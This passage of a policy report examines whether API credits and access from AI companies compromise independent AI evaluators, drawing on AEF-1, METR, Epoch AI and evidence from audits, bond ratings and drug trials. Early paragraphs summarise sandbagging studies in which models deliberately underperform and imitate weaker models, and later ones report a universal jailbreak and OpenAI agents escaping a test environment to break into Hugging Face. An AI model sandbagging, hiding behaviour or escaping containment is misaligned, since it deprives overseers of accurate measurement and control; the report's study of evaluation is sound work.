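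In that experiment, a larger and more varied set of queries helped more than white-box access. But the gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. They largely disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned from examples and then received the stronger training against confessing. The agent was also bad at using some of the tools and sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence, so a skilled person might have got more out of the internals. The best tools also need controls that a company's API may not offer, such as writing the start of the model's reply.

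Queries did much worse against models that hid an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests ("sandbagged"), and had another team try to identify them. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts failed because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, including its mistakes. Detectors that read the models' internals did better, but gave false alarms on harmless quirks such as double negatives.

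The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing. However, training on a single worked example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was an unreliable way to tell the two apart. This is acceptable for an evaluator measuring how dangerous a model is, because the improved score is the one that matters. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models, which underperformed unless they were given a password, may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms without being set up to do so.

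### Which evaluations credits make possible

Some companies sell the ability to train a model on one's own examples, which counts as grey-box access, so money can buy more than black-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful way to separate what money can buy from what it can't. It defines three levels of access, based on what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them, and how long they have, and matches these levels to the standards in the EU's Code of Practice. The table compares the model access at each level with what credits can buy for a closed model.

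| Level | Model access | What credits can buy |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; raw reasoning; versions without safety training; filters switched off on request | Queries to the released model, with its safeguards on |
| AL2 | Adds training on the evaluator's own examples, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Some of these, for models on which the company sells them |
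| AL3 | Adds full access to activations, gradients and filters, and free choice of training method | Nothing |

So credits alone don't provide even AL1 access. If a released model fails to give instructions for a dangerous procedure, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether it can't produce them or has been trained not to. A version without safety training would help answer this, but the company doesn't sell one. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on how fast customers can send queries may prevent an evaluator from running enough tests. As of January 2026, they knew of no case of a company giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model.

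Credits have one advantage over privileged access: they give evaluators more time. Under Charnock and colleagues' access levels, evaluators should get at least 20 business days, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A customer can keep testing for as long as the model is on sale, but that testing comes too late to influence the decision to release it.

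The further claim by Charnock and colleagues that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable" seems too strong. They themselves suggest that word probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation, because the evaluator then needs fewer samples. More samples can also make up for missing probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities give the model's chance of answering correctly, which is as good as repeating the question indefinitely. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, having them would reduce the standard error from 5.0 percentage points with one run per task to 3.9. Five runs per task would reduce it to 4.1, so an evaluator without the probabilities can get almost the same precision by paying for more runs. Probabilities offer no such shortcut for an agent that works through a long task, so the evaluator has to pay for the runs.

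Credits are therefore well suited to measuring how well a released model can hack, program or handle customer service, how differently it treats two groups, and how often it makes a fairly common mistake. They can also pay for broad searches for ways around its safeguards, if the evaluator has permission to look. A bigger budget makes these tests more precise or more thorough, and the evaluator needs no access beyond what the developer sells.

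Credits are a poor way to rule out a very rare or deliberately concealed fault, to show that a model has no hidden abilities, or to check that a developer's answers to an auditor are genuine. They can't pay for any testing before a model is released. GPU-hours remove much of the difficulty for open-weight models, but not for closed ones.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. More credits would not have changed any of those terms.

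## What makes an evaluator independent

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in may or may not count as independent, depending on the definition. An evaluator is independent to the extent that it can choose what to test, how to test it and what to publish without undue influence from those who supply its resources. It must also be able to keep working if a supplier withdraws, because otherwise the supplier can take those freedoms away.

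### The parts of the definition

Choice of target means choosing both which model to test and which risk to test for. A company limits this choice when, for example, it invites outsiders to test whether a model helps with biological weapons but not whether it deceives its users. Donated resources can also limit it unintentionally. One company's credits work only on that company's models, so an evaluator that relies on donated credits will tend to do more testing on models from generous companies.

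Choosing a method includes choosing the tasks, the scaffold and the token limit. A company could make its model look much less dangerous by setting a low token limit for the evaluator, without disputing any of the findings.

An evaluator can be free to publish even if the developer may point out factual errors or ask it to leave out trade secrets. The developer's influence becomes undue when it can change or suppress a conclusion. SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, has a similar policy. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results because they are unfavourable.

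One can judge an evaluator's ability to continue by asking what work would stop if its largest supplier left tomorrow. That ability affects the evaluator's other freedoms too. An evaluator whose contract gives it full control of its report may still soften it because the evaluator would have to close without the next contract. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk created when evaluators depend on revenue from the companies they evaluate.

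Independence is separate from capacity, which is how much an evaluator is able to test. A retired engineer with a laptop and no funders would be completely independent but could test very little, while an AI company's own safety team can test a great deal but isn't independent. The Princeton-led team that skipped a $20,000 test lacked capacity, since nobody had told it to skip the test. When only the company under test can supply the missing capacity, an evaluator that accepts the company's credits can test more but may lose some independence.

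Expertise is harder to reconcile with independence, because many people who know how AI companies train and test their models learned it by working at one. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report evaluating OpenAI, and that the report's conflict-of-interest checklist did not show the earlier job. Barring everyone who has worked in the industry would remove that conflict, but it would also exclude some of the people best able to notice when a company is misleading them.

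Readers can rarely observe influence directly, so they judge by visible signs such as who paid. An evaluator can therefore be independent in practice but look compromised, or the reverse. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the auditing laws, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can pose a conflict of interest. Such a contract makes the evaluator look compromised whatever it writes. Disclosing the contract helps readers decide how far to trust the result, but doesn't remove any influence the company has.

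### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard for evaluators, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist. The table lists its provisions on control and conflicts of interest and the gaps Bak-Coleman identifies in each.

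| Provision | What it requires | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control (2.2) | The company being tested did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by a competitor of that company |
| Conflicts (2.4) | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Donors' own stakes in AI companies |
| Ownership (2.4, item 3) | The evaluator discloses any equity stake that a competitor holds in it | No bar on doing the work anyway |
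| Employment (2.4, item 5) | The evaluator states whether staff on the evaluation also work for the company or its direct competitors | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, has explained how it applies it to payment and access. It refuses any funding contingent on results. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, does other assessments without payment, and discloses in its public reports which ones were paid for. Under "access and resources", it asks for model versions close to the ones the public will get, as well as versions without safety filters or safety training, and it tells readers if its access was inadequate. Its list under that heading covers only the model, not who supplies the tokens.

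The control provision might still cover tokens. If an evaluator could not operate without one company's credits, that company would have considerable financial power over it, even without giving it cash. But the provision asks whether a company "did not exercise" control, so it seems to miss power that a company has but has not yet used.

Future access is the clearest example. An evaluator that hopes to test a company's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, even if nobody at the company mentions it. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this, and it's hard to see how any checklist could. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators to reduce capture. Rotation might help, because an evaluator that isn't coming back has less to lose by being harsh, but it would also replace people just as they had learned how the company works.

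The gaps in the employment question are much easier to close. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and AEF-1 could adopt a similar period. For competitors, Bak-Coleman points to American heart-disease guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to a rival manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. He applies this to Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the control provision would not block the assessment on that ground. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

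These are good criticisms of the wording, but they don't show that anyone altered a finding. In one example, from an assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR had told readers more than that question required, which counts partly in its favour.

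*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to a set of evaluation projects and notes that it fits some of them imperfectly because it was designed for outside tests of developers' systems.

AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, calls for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that do no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no "payment or other reward" contingent on their findings. "Other reward" is broad enough to include API credits. The letter also calls for funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence that they will keep their funding after an unflattering report.

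### Whether free tokens are payment

Donated tokens have a market price, the company can stop donating them, and they free the evaluator's cash for other uses. Suppose an evaluator planned to spend $100,000 on tokens and then receives credits that would cost $300,000 at list price. It can now spend that $100,000 on salaries, just as if the company had given it the cash. The other $200,000 of credits pays for tests it would not otherwise have run. The gift is therefore worth at least $100,000 to the evaluator, but probably less than $300,000, because it had not thought the extra tests worth buying.

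Some researchers already treat free tokens as an interest to declare. *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of AI systems for businesses, states that no vendor supplied credits, discounted access or free use of a model. The researchers' employer paid for the study's tokens, which cost only $245.99. That employer also sells AI systems, so a few hundred dollars of free tokens would have been a minor conflict by comparison, but the researchers evidently thought readers would want to know whether they had received any.

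The opposing argument is that API credits can't pay salaries, which are usually the larger expense, and that the evaluator uses them up testing the AI company's own product. They resemble the free copy that a publisher sends to a book reviewer, which few people would call a wage. Paying full price would also be an odd way to secure independence, since it would give money from taxpayers or the evaluator's donors to the companies being tested.

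Free tokens are comparable to a review copy only when an evaluator spends them on testing the donor's models. METR also uses its free tokens for research and engineering. Tokens used to write an evaluator's software replace a tool it would otherwise have to buy, and they may also replace some labour, now that models can do much of a programmer's work. Tokens can't pay salaries, but that matters less if they let an evaluator employ fewer people.

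Free tokens are payment in kind to the extent that they replace something the evaluator would have bought. That alone doesn't make the evaluator dependent, because the terms of the payment matter as much as its value. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, sets out its terms in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks its clients for fair market value. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, takes no grants or investments from those clients outside the contracts, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

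Apollo takes payment, but a contract can at least fix in advance what the company owes. A company that gives tokens with no fixed term can reconsider the gift after every report. An evaluator that accepts free tokens would be safer with a written commitment to a set quantity for a set period, regardless of what the evaluator finds. It should also publish the tokens' value at list price, because a reader can't tell from a word like "significant" how much the evaluator depends on them.

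### METR's money, tokens and access

METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies. It now also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?* page. In 2025, it was still open to such donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule makes sense, since employees may own shares in their company and lose money if an evaluation goes badly. But METR still accepts free tokens from AI companies, which probably give a company more leverage than a donation from one of its engineers did.

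That leverage may be fairly small. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* page reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Two evaluations a week, at an illustrative $10,000 each, would cost $1.04 million a year, or about 1.5 per cent of that sum. METR probably uses many more tokens than this assumes, and the commitments may cover several years. Even so, METR could probably afford to keep testing a company's public models if that company stopped supplying free tokens.

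Public funding can't replace the access that AI companies give evaluators. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' written reasoning. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and at OpenAI. METR couldn't continue this work if the companies withdrew their permission.

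*Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement from METR's early years that mentions non-public access and compute credits from companies, and explains that METR did not yet have formal arrangements for access. Donations have since made METR much less dependent on the credits, but donors cannot give it access to unreleased models.

### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

Epoch AI developed the FrontierMath benchmark with funding from OpenAI. It launched the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning the funding, then disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership sooner, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who contributed problems about the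 partnership.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI made Epoch AI change the problems or the scoring, so Epoch AI seems to have kept control of its method. But it was not free to disclose who had paid, which was an essential fact. Earlier disclosure would have solved only part of the problem, because OpenAI would still have had answers that its rivals did not. Anyone comparing o3 with another company's model had to trust that OpenAI had not used those answers.

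Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists OpenAI's support for the benchmark and two further FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026. On the same page, Epoch AI commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access agreements. Before accepting work, Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It might still have made the original mistake if it had considered this only for the benchmark and the results, and not for the terms of the contract. A public or philanthropic funder could avoid the same mistake by requiring evaluators to publish those terms from the start.

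### Evaluators with one main funder

Epoch AI is also an example of dependence on a single philanthropic funder. The donations with stated amounts on its page total about $50.1 million since 2022, and $47.8 million of that (96 per cent) came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The list leaves out gifts below $70,000 and gives no amounts for contract work, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income is lower.

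One of those grants, made in July 2026, provided $600,000 for compute. No AI company can withdraw that money, which makes it safer than donated credits for an evaluator that might criticise one. But Epoch AI would probably have to shrink if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support in general unpredictable. A grant-maker can also influence what evaluators study without making any demands, by paying for some projects and not others.

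Philanthropists may have interests in the industry too. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve members belong to one network of donors, board members and former AI company staff. Such overlap is a reason to want more varied funders, because donors who share a view of which risks matter may all neglect the same ones, but it is weaker evidence that any donor has protected a company. Evaluators' own investments can also create conflicts of interest. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it may gain when companies it evaluates do well.

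A government evaluator needs no money from companies or philanthropists, but its government may have plans for AI. Britain's institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). When Britain became coordinator of the international network of evaluators, DSIT (2025) described the network's mission as making trust "the foundation of progress". A department that wants people to trust and use AI may prefer reassuring results or steer its evaluators away from politically awkward risks.

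The American agenda is more explicit. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that the government's AI consortium will work on evaluating AI systems and promoting American ones. These priorities can also influence evaluators outside government. METR lists itself as a member of the consortium, using the consortium's old name, and receives money from the British institute and the European AI Office.

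The British institute has nevertheless published results that a company would not welcome. In its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, experts found a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the model's safeguards, in only six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Although public money paid for the experts' work, they still needed OpenAI's cooperation to check the fix.

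## Evidence on whether the payer changes the findings

Researchers have measured how the payer affects findings in pollution audits, bond ratings and drug trials. The best of that evidence is far stronger than any available on AI evaluators, but it is hard to tell how much of it applies to a gift of API credits.

### The Gujarat trial

The study with the strongest design is a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit annual audits. In the usual system, the plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in each of three seasons, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertifies auditors every two years and can strike off any who file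 false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues changed the system for two years at about half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, which they picked at random. The new system had four parts:

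- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
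- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. For particles in chimney gas, auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants as over the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, so the plants appeared to pass narrowly. Across all pollutants, auditors reported 84.5 per cent of readings as within the limits, compared with 55.7 per cent in the back-checks. The difference, about 29 percentage points, is the rate of false passes. The new system cut that rate by roughly 80 per cent, to about 5 points.

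Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of them in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, and readings under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass. More honest auditors joining the new system can't explain that difference. The same-firm comparison of how far readings differed from their back-checks also favoured the new system, but that result could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

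About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the control plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and a few control plants with extreme readings account for part of it. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Plants cleaned up when an honest report would have exposed them to a severe penalty. AI companies would probably respond in the same way, so more honest evaluations may change little at a company that faces no penalty for a bad one.

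### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from central payment. Duflo and colleagues explain that the sample was too small to test each part separately. They also doubt that some parts would have worked alone. If a pool paid the auditors but plants chose them, plants could still look for a lenient one. Back-checks would do little if auditors still won business by being known as lenient. If nobody checked their work, auditors could keep a higher fee without doing better audits. Random assignment would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements.

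Auditors in the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before the accuracy bonus was introduced, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation. Their readings then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time.

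A pool of API credits would copy only the trial's central payment, and only partly, because credits don't pay for labour. The trial therefore gives little reason to think such a pool would change what evaluators report. It supports much more strongly a pool that also assigned evaluators to models and repeated some of their tests, as some AI auditing proposals recommend.

The Gujarat market also had some features that AI evaluation lacks. Plants had to buy an audit and could hire a different auditor next time, while many evaluators who use donated credits choose their own targets and have no client to lose. A company can still select for leniency to some extent by giving credits only to evaluators it expects to be friendly. But inventing results is riskier for an AI evaluator than it was for a Gujarat auditor, because anyone with an account can repeat a published test on a released model.

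That also makes back-checks fairly easy to copy. Take the earlier example of 100 tasks with five runs each, which cost $10,000. If a second team repeats the evaluation on the same tasks, the difficulty of the tasks cancels out, and only variation between runs can separate the two scores. The standard error of the difference is

√(2W / nk) = √(2 × 0.10 / 500) = 2 percentage points

so a gap of more than about 4 points would call for an explanation. Repeating one evaluation in five, as in Gujarat, would add 20 per cent to a pool's token bill. However, a second team that copied the original settings would catch only invented or miscounted results. If the first evaluator had chosen a token limit low enough to make the model look harmless, the second team would find this out only by choosing its own limit.

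### Bond ratings when the issuer pays

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this switch as a natural experiment and compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

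While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers too. S&P's ratings rose by about 20 per cent of a rating category on average, which reduced the interest issuers paid by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year. According to Jiang and colleagues, S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. A general increase in generosity would probably have raised all of S&P's ratings.

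Because Moody's was the benchmark, though, the comparison can't show which agency was right. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looks at what later happened to the issuers and interprets the same switch more favourably. After agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than those of agencies that charged investors. More optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gave the agency better private information. Both results could be true, since S&P may have been too harsh when it had less information, and the riskiest issuers may have had the most information to share.

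This defence of letting the issuer pay is relevant to AI evaluators who work inside a company, because they learn things that outsiders don't. It doesn't support donated credits, because an evaluator with free credits generally sees the same released model as a paying customer. The credits give the company some leverage over the evaluator without giving the evaluator any more information.

The finding about fees may apply better to AI evaluators. If influence grows with the amount at stake, donated credits should influence an evaluator like METR least, since tokens are probably a small part of its budget, and a university group that would have to stop without the credits most. This is only an inference from bond ratings, and the raters had more discretion than an evaluator that scores its tests automatically. Evaluators still have some discretion in choosing the scaffold and the token limit,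 and more in describing what a score means.

### Drug trials with industry funding

Cochrane's 2017 systematic review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covers 75 papers that compare studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). So if 50 of every 100 studies without industry sponsorship found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

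The standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A study can therefore satisfy every item on a checklist such as AEF-1 and still favor its sponsor. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83), so it may help to read an AI evaluation's scores before its summary.

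Companies may sponsor trials of the drugs they expect to work, or choose weak drugs for comparison. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with both problems by comparing trials that tested the same set of drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials in her data, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations.

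Oostrom found that trials with different sponsors used similar patients, doses and durations. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and this accounted for most of the sponsorship effect. The effect was smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, a policy they announced in 2004.

Drug sponsorship is usually a much closer relationship than a gift of API credits. Cochrane includes trials that companies ran themselves, and Oostrom counts a trial as sponsored if, among other things, the company funded it or employed one of the authors. She also counts trials where the company appears only in the acknowledgements, but doesn't report a separate effect for those trials. The sizes of these effects are therefore weak evidence about the effect of API credits.

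An AI evaluator who receives credits could bias the published findings without changing any numbers, by delaying an embarrassing result or never writing it up. A pool could guard against this by requiring evaluators to register their plans before testing and post their results by a fixed date. This would add little to the cost, and an AI company could attach the same conditions to its own credits.

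### Who controls AI evaluations in Africa

The closest evidence about AI evaluators is *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a 2026 study by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues. They assess evaluation projects using a framework called PAAI, which stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes "design authority", which is control over what to test and how to score it, and "infrastructure authority", which is control over the compute, data, funding and access to models. Access means the terms on which evaluators can use these resources. Adequacy means that the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform. Independence means that evaluators can choose, run, publish and continue their tests without someone else's approval.

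Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve projects on African languages, institutions or users from November 2022 to December 2025. Three researchers separately rated each project using public documents and then settled their disagreements. The table shows the six projects in which an African team led the design and ran models.

| Project | What it ran on | Control of infrastructure | Independence |
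|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI (speech recognition) | Hewlett Foundation grant | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti (sentiment in tweets) | University machines and paid cloud services | African-led | High |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM (language model) | Free Microsoft cloud credits | Partial | Partial |
| Uhura (questions in six languages) | Free OpenAI credits | External | Partial |
| AfroBench (tests in 64 languages) | Google Cloud and OpenAI credits | External | Partial |
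| IrokoBench (tests in 17 languages) | Grants and credits from five sources | External | Partial |

Of the other six projects, two ran no models. In two more, no African researcher helped with the design or analysis, so Adan and colleagues did not rate them. They rated the remaining two, Kenya's contributions to international joint tests, as having minimal or no independence. Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti, which controlled both design and infrastructure, received a high rating.

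Much of this result follows from the definitions. Adan and colleagues counted resources as the evaluator's own if the provider could not withdraw them at will during the funded period. Under that rule, a philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own, but company credits count only partly. They defined partial independence as controlling the design and publication while depending on infrastructure that its provider can withdraw. A team that depended on company credits therefore could not receive a high rating, even if it published a scathing report.

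They acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is "partly built into the definitions", but "partly" understates this for projects that depend on credits. They say the cases provide evidence beyond the definitions, because control of the design alone never raised a project above partial independence. But for teams whose credits could be withdrawn, that result also follows from how they defined the ratings. They also did not apply their coding rule entirely consistently. Under that rule, Uhura and AfroBench should have received the same infrastructure rating as Lelapa, though this would not have changed their independence ratings.

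The projects also did different kinds of work. Sunbird and SAfriSenti trained or adapted models that they could run on machines they controlled, and Sunbird's study needed only about 20 GPU-hours. Uhura tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could have closed its accounts even if a foundation had paid for the tokens. Some of the difference in independence therefore comes from the choice between open-weight and closed models, and replacing the credits with a grant would not have removed it.

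The study is more useful as evidence about whether projects keep their access to compute, because it did not test whether any project's findings favoured the company that supplied its credits. All the projects in the table except Uhura benchmarked models' abilities. None of these five documents any compute beyond the current project, which a team would need to keep testing new models. Sunbird's grant also had to be renewed.

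Adan and colleagues also looked at whether the same division of control appears outside Africa. They compiled 29 records of the roles member institutes played in three joint tests by the international network of government evaluators. In 8 of these records, the institute led all or part of an exercise, and it ran models in all 8. Institutes ran models in only 5 of the other 21. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Canada, a much richer country, has no recorded model runs either, so national income can't be the only explanation. Seven of the 29 records contain no documented role, and the reports don't say whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models themselves.

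The joint tests also suggest that control of infrastructure might affect findings even when nobody is trying to favour a funder. In the third exercise, automated marking differed from human reviewers' marking in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model used, and was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the automated markers. It isn't possible to tell from the records whether this lack of control caused the errors. An evaluator with its own compute could at least run the tests again with a different marker, and a pool could pay for that.

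### Credits and the choice of models

The largest dataset that separates credits from other funding covers scientists in general. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) analysed 104,226 papers that cite AI models and extracted funding information from their acknowledgements. Compared with otherwise similar papers, those that credited a company's cloud or API programme were less likely to centre on an open-weight model, while those that acknowledged donated hardware or time on a public supercomputer were more likely to do so.

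This pattern could arise because the type of support influences which models researchers study, or because scientists who have already decided to use a closed model have more reason to apply for API credits. Trišović and Sivaloganathan present it as an association, not as cause and effect, and the estimate for credits was not stable among papers with complete records. Their data also don't show whether scientists who received credits reported better results for the donor's model. Funders have reason to let evaluators choose between credits and GPU-hours, since offering only credits may steer them towards closed models.

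### The study that nobody has done

No published study appears to compare the findings of AI evaluations by who supplied the credits. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that financial ties between developers and the companies that run private leaderboards could bias the rankings, and proposes that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement", but it doesn't measure any bias. The simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* includes a version of evaluator capture, but its two modes gave results in opposite directions, so it offers a hypothesis to test rather than evidence about real evaluators.

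Oostrom's method would be the cheapest way to start. Researchers would collect evaluations that tested the same two models, A and B, on the same benchmark, and record who supplied the API credits. If A beats B by an average of 6 points when A's developer donated the credits and 3 points when the evaluator paid, the estimated effect of the donation is 3 points. Comparing the gap between the models, rather than A's score alone, removes differences in difficulty between evaluations that affect both models equally.

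Researchers would have to decide in advance which results count as favourable. A high score helps a company on a customer-service test but can embarrass it on a hacking test. Free credits might even make the donor's model look more dangerous, because an evaluator can afford to let it work for longer. The British institute's hacking results rose when it raised its token limit. A study that ignored token limits could wrongly attribute such a rise to who provided the tokens.

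A randomised trial would avoid this problem. An administrator could hold two stocks of credits for the same model, one donated by the developer and the other bought with public or philanthropic money. It would assign each evaluator to one stock at random and give everyone the same number of tokens. Evaluators would know the source of their credits, and those using donated credits would know that the developer would decide whether to renew them. All evaluators would register their plans beforehand but choose their own scaffolds and token limits, since the source of the credits might influence these choices. A separate team would repeat a sample of the evaluations with its own settings. The administrator would then compare the two groups' scores, the wording of their conclusions, and how many evaluations each group never published.

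The cost depends on how small an effect the trial needs to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, it would need about 63 evaluations in each group, or 126 in total, which would cost $1.26 million in tokens at $10,000 each. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.17 standard deviations that Oostrom found would take about 1,090 evaluations in total and cost $10.9 million. Having each evaluator work under both arrangements, as some Gujarat auditors did, could reduce these numbers considerably. Much cheaper tests would also reduce the cost, but if influence depends on the amount at stake, a trial with $200 grants might miss an effect that larger grants have.

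A trial might underestimate the influence of credits in ordinary use, because a company would have to agree to take part and would know that researchers were watching. The companies that agreed might also be the least likely to punish a critical evaluator. Comparing existing evaluations avoids that problem but depends on honest disclosure. Companies would need to publish a list of everyone who received credits, including those who never published anything, and evaluators would need to state the source and list price of their tokens. A new pool could require its recipients to do the same from the first round of awards.

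## Credits, free tokens and access given by AI companies

AI companies give small grants of API credits to researchers who apply. They also give a few chosen organisations free tokens, unreleased models or desks inside the company, which are worth far more but come with stricter conditions.

### From application to expiry

Evaluators can apply to OpenAI for up to $1,000 in credits, according to its *Researcher Access Program application*. The form asks for their research question and how they plan to use OpenAI's products, and OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. The credits take four to six weeks to arrive and work on any publicly available model. They expire after 12 months, and OpenAI doesn't extend or renew them.

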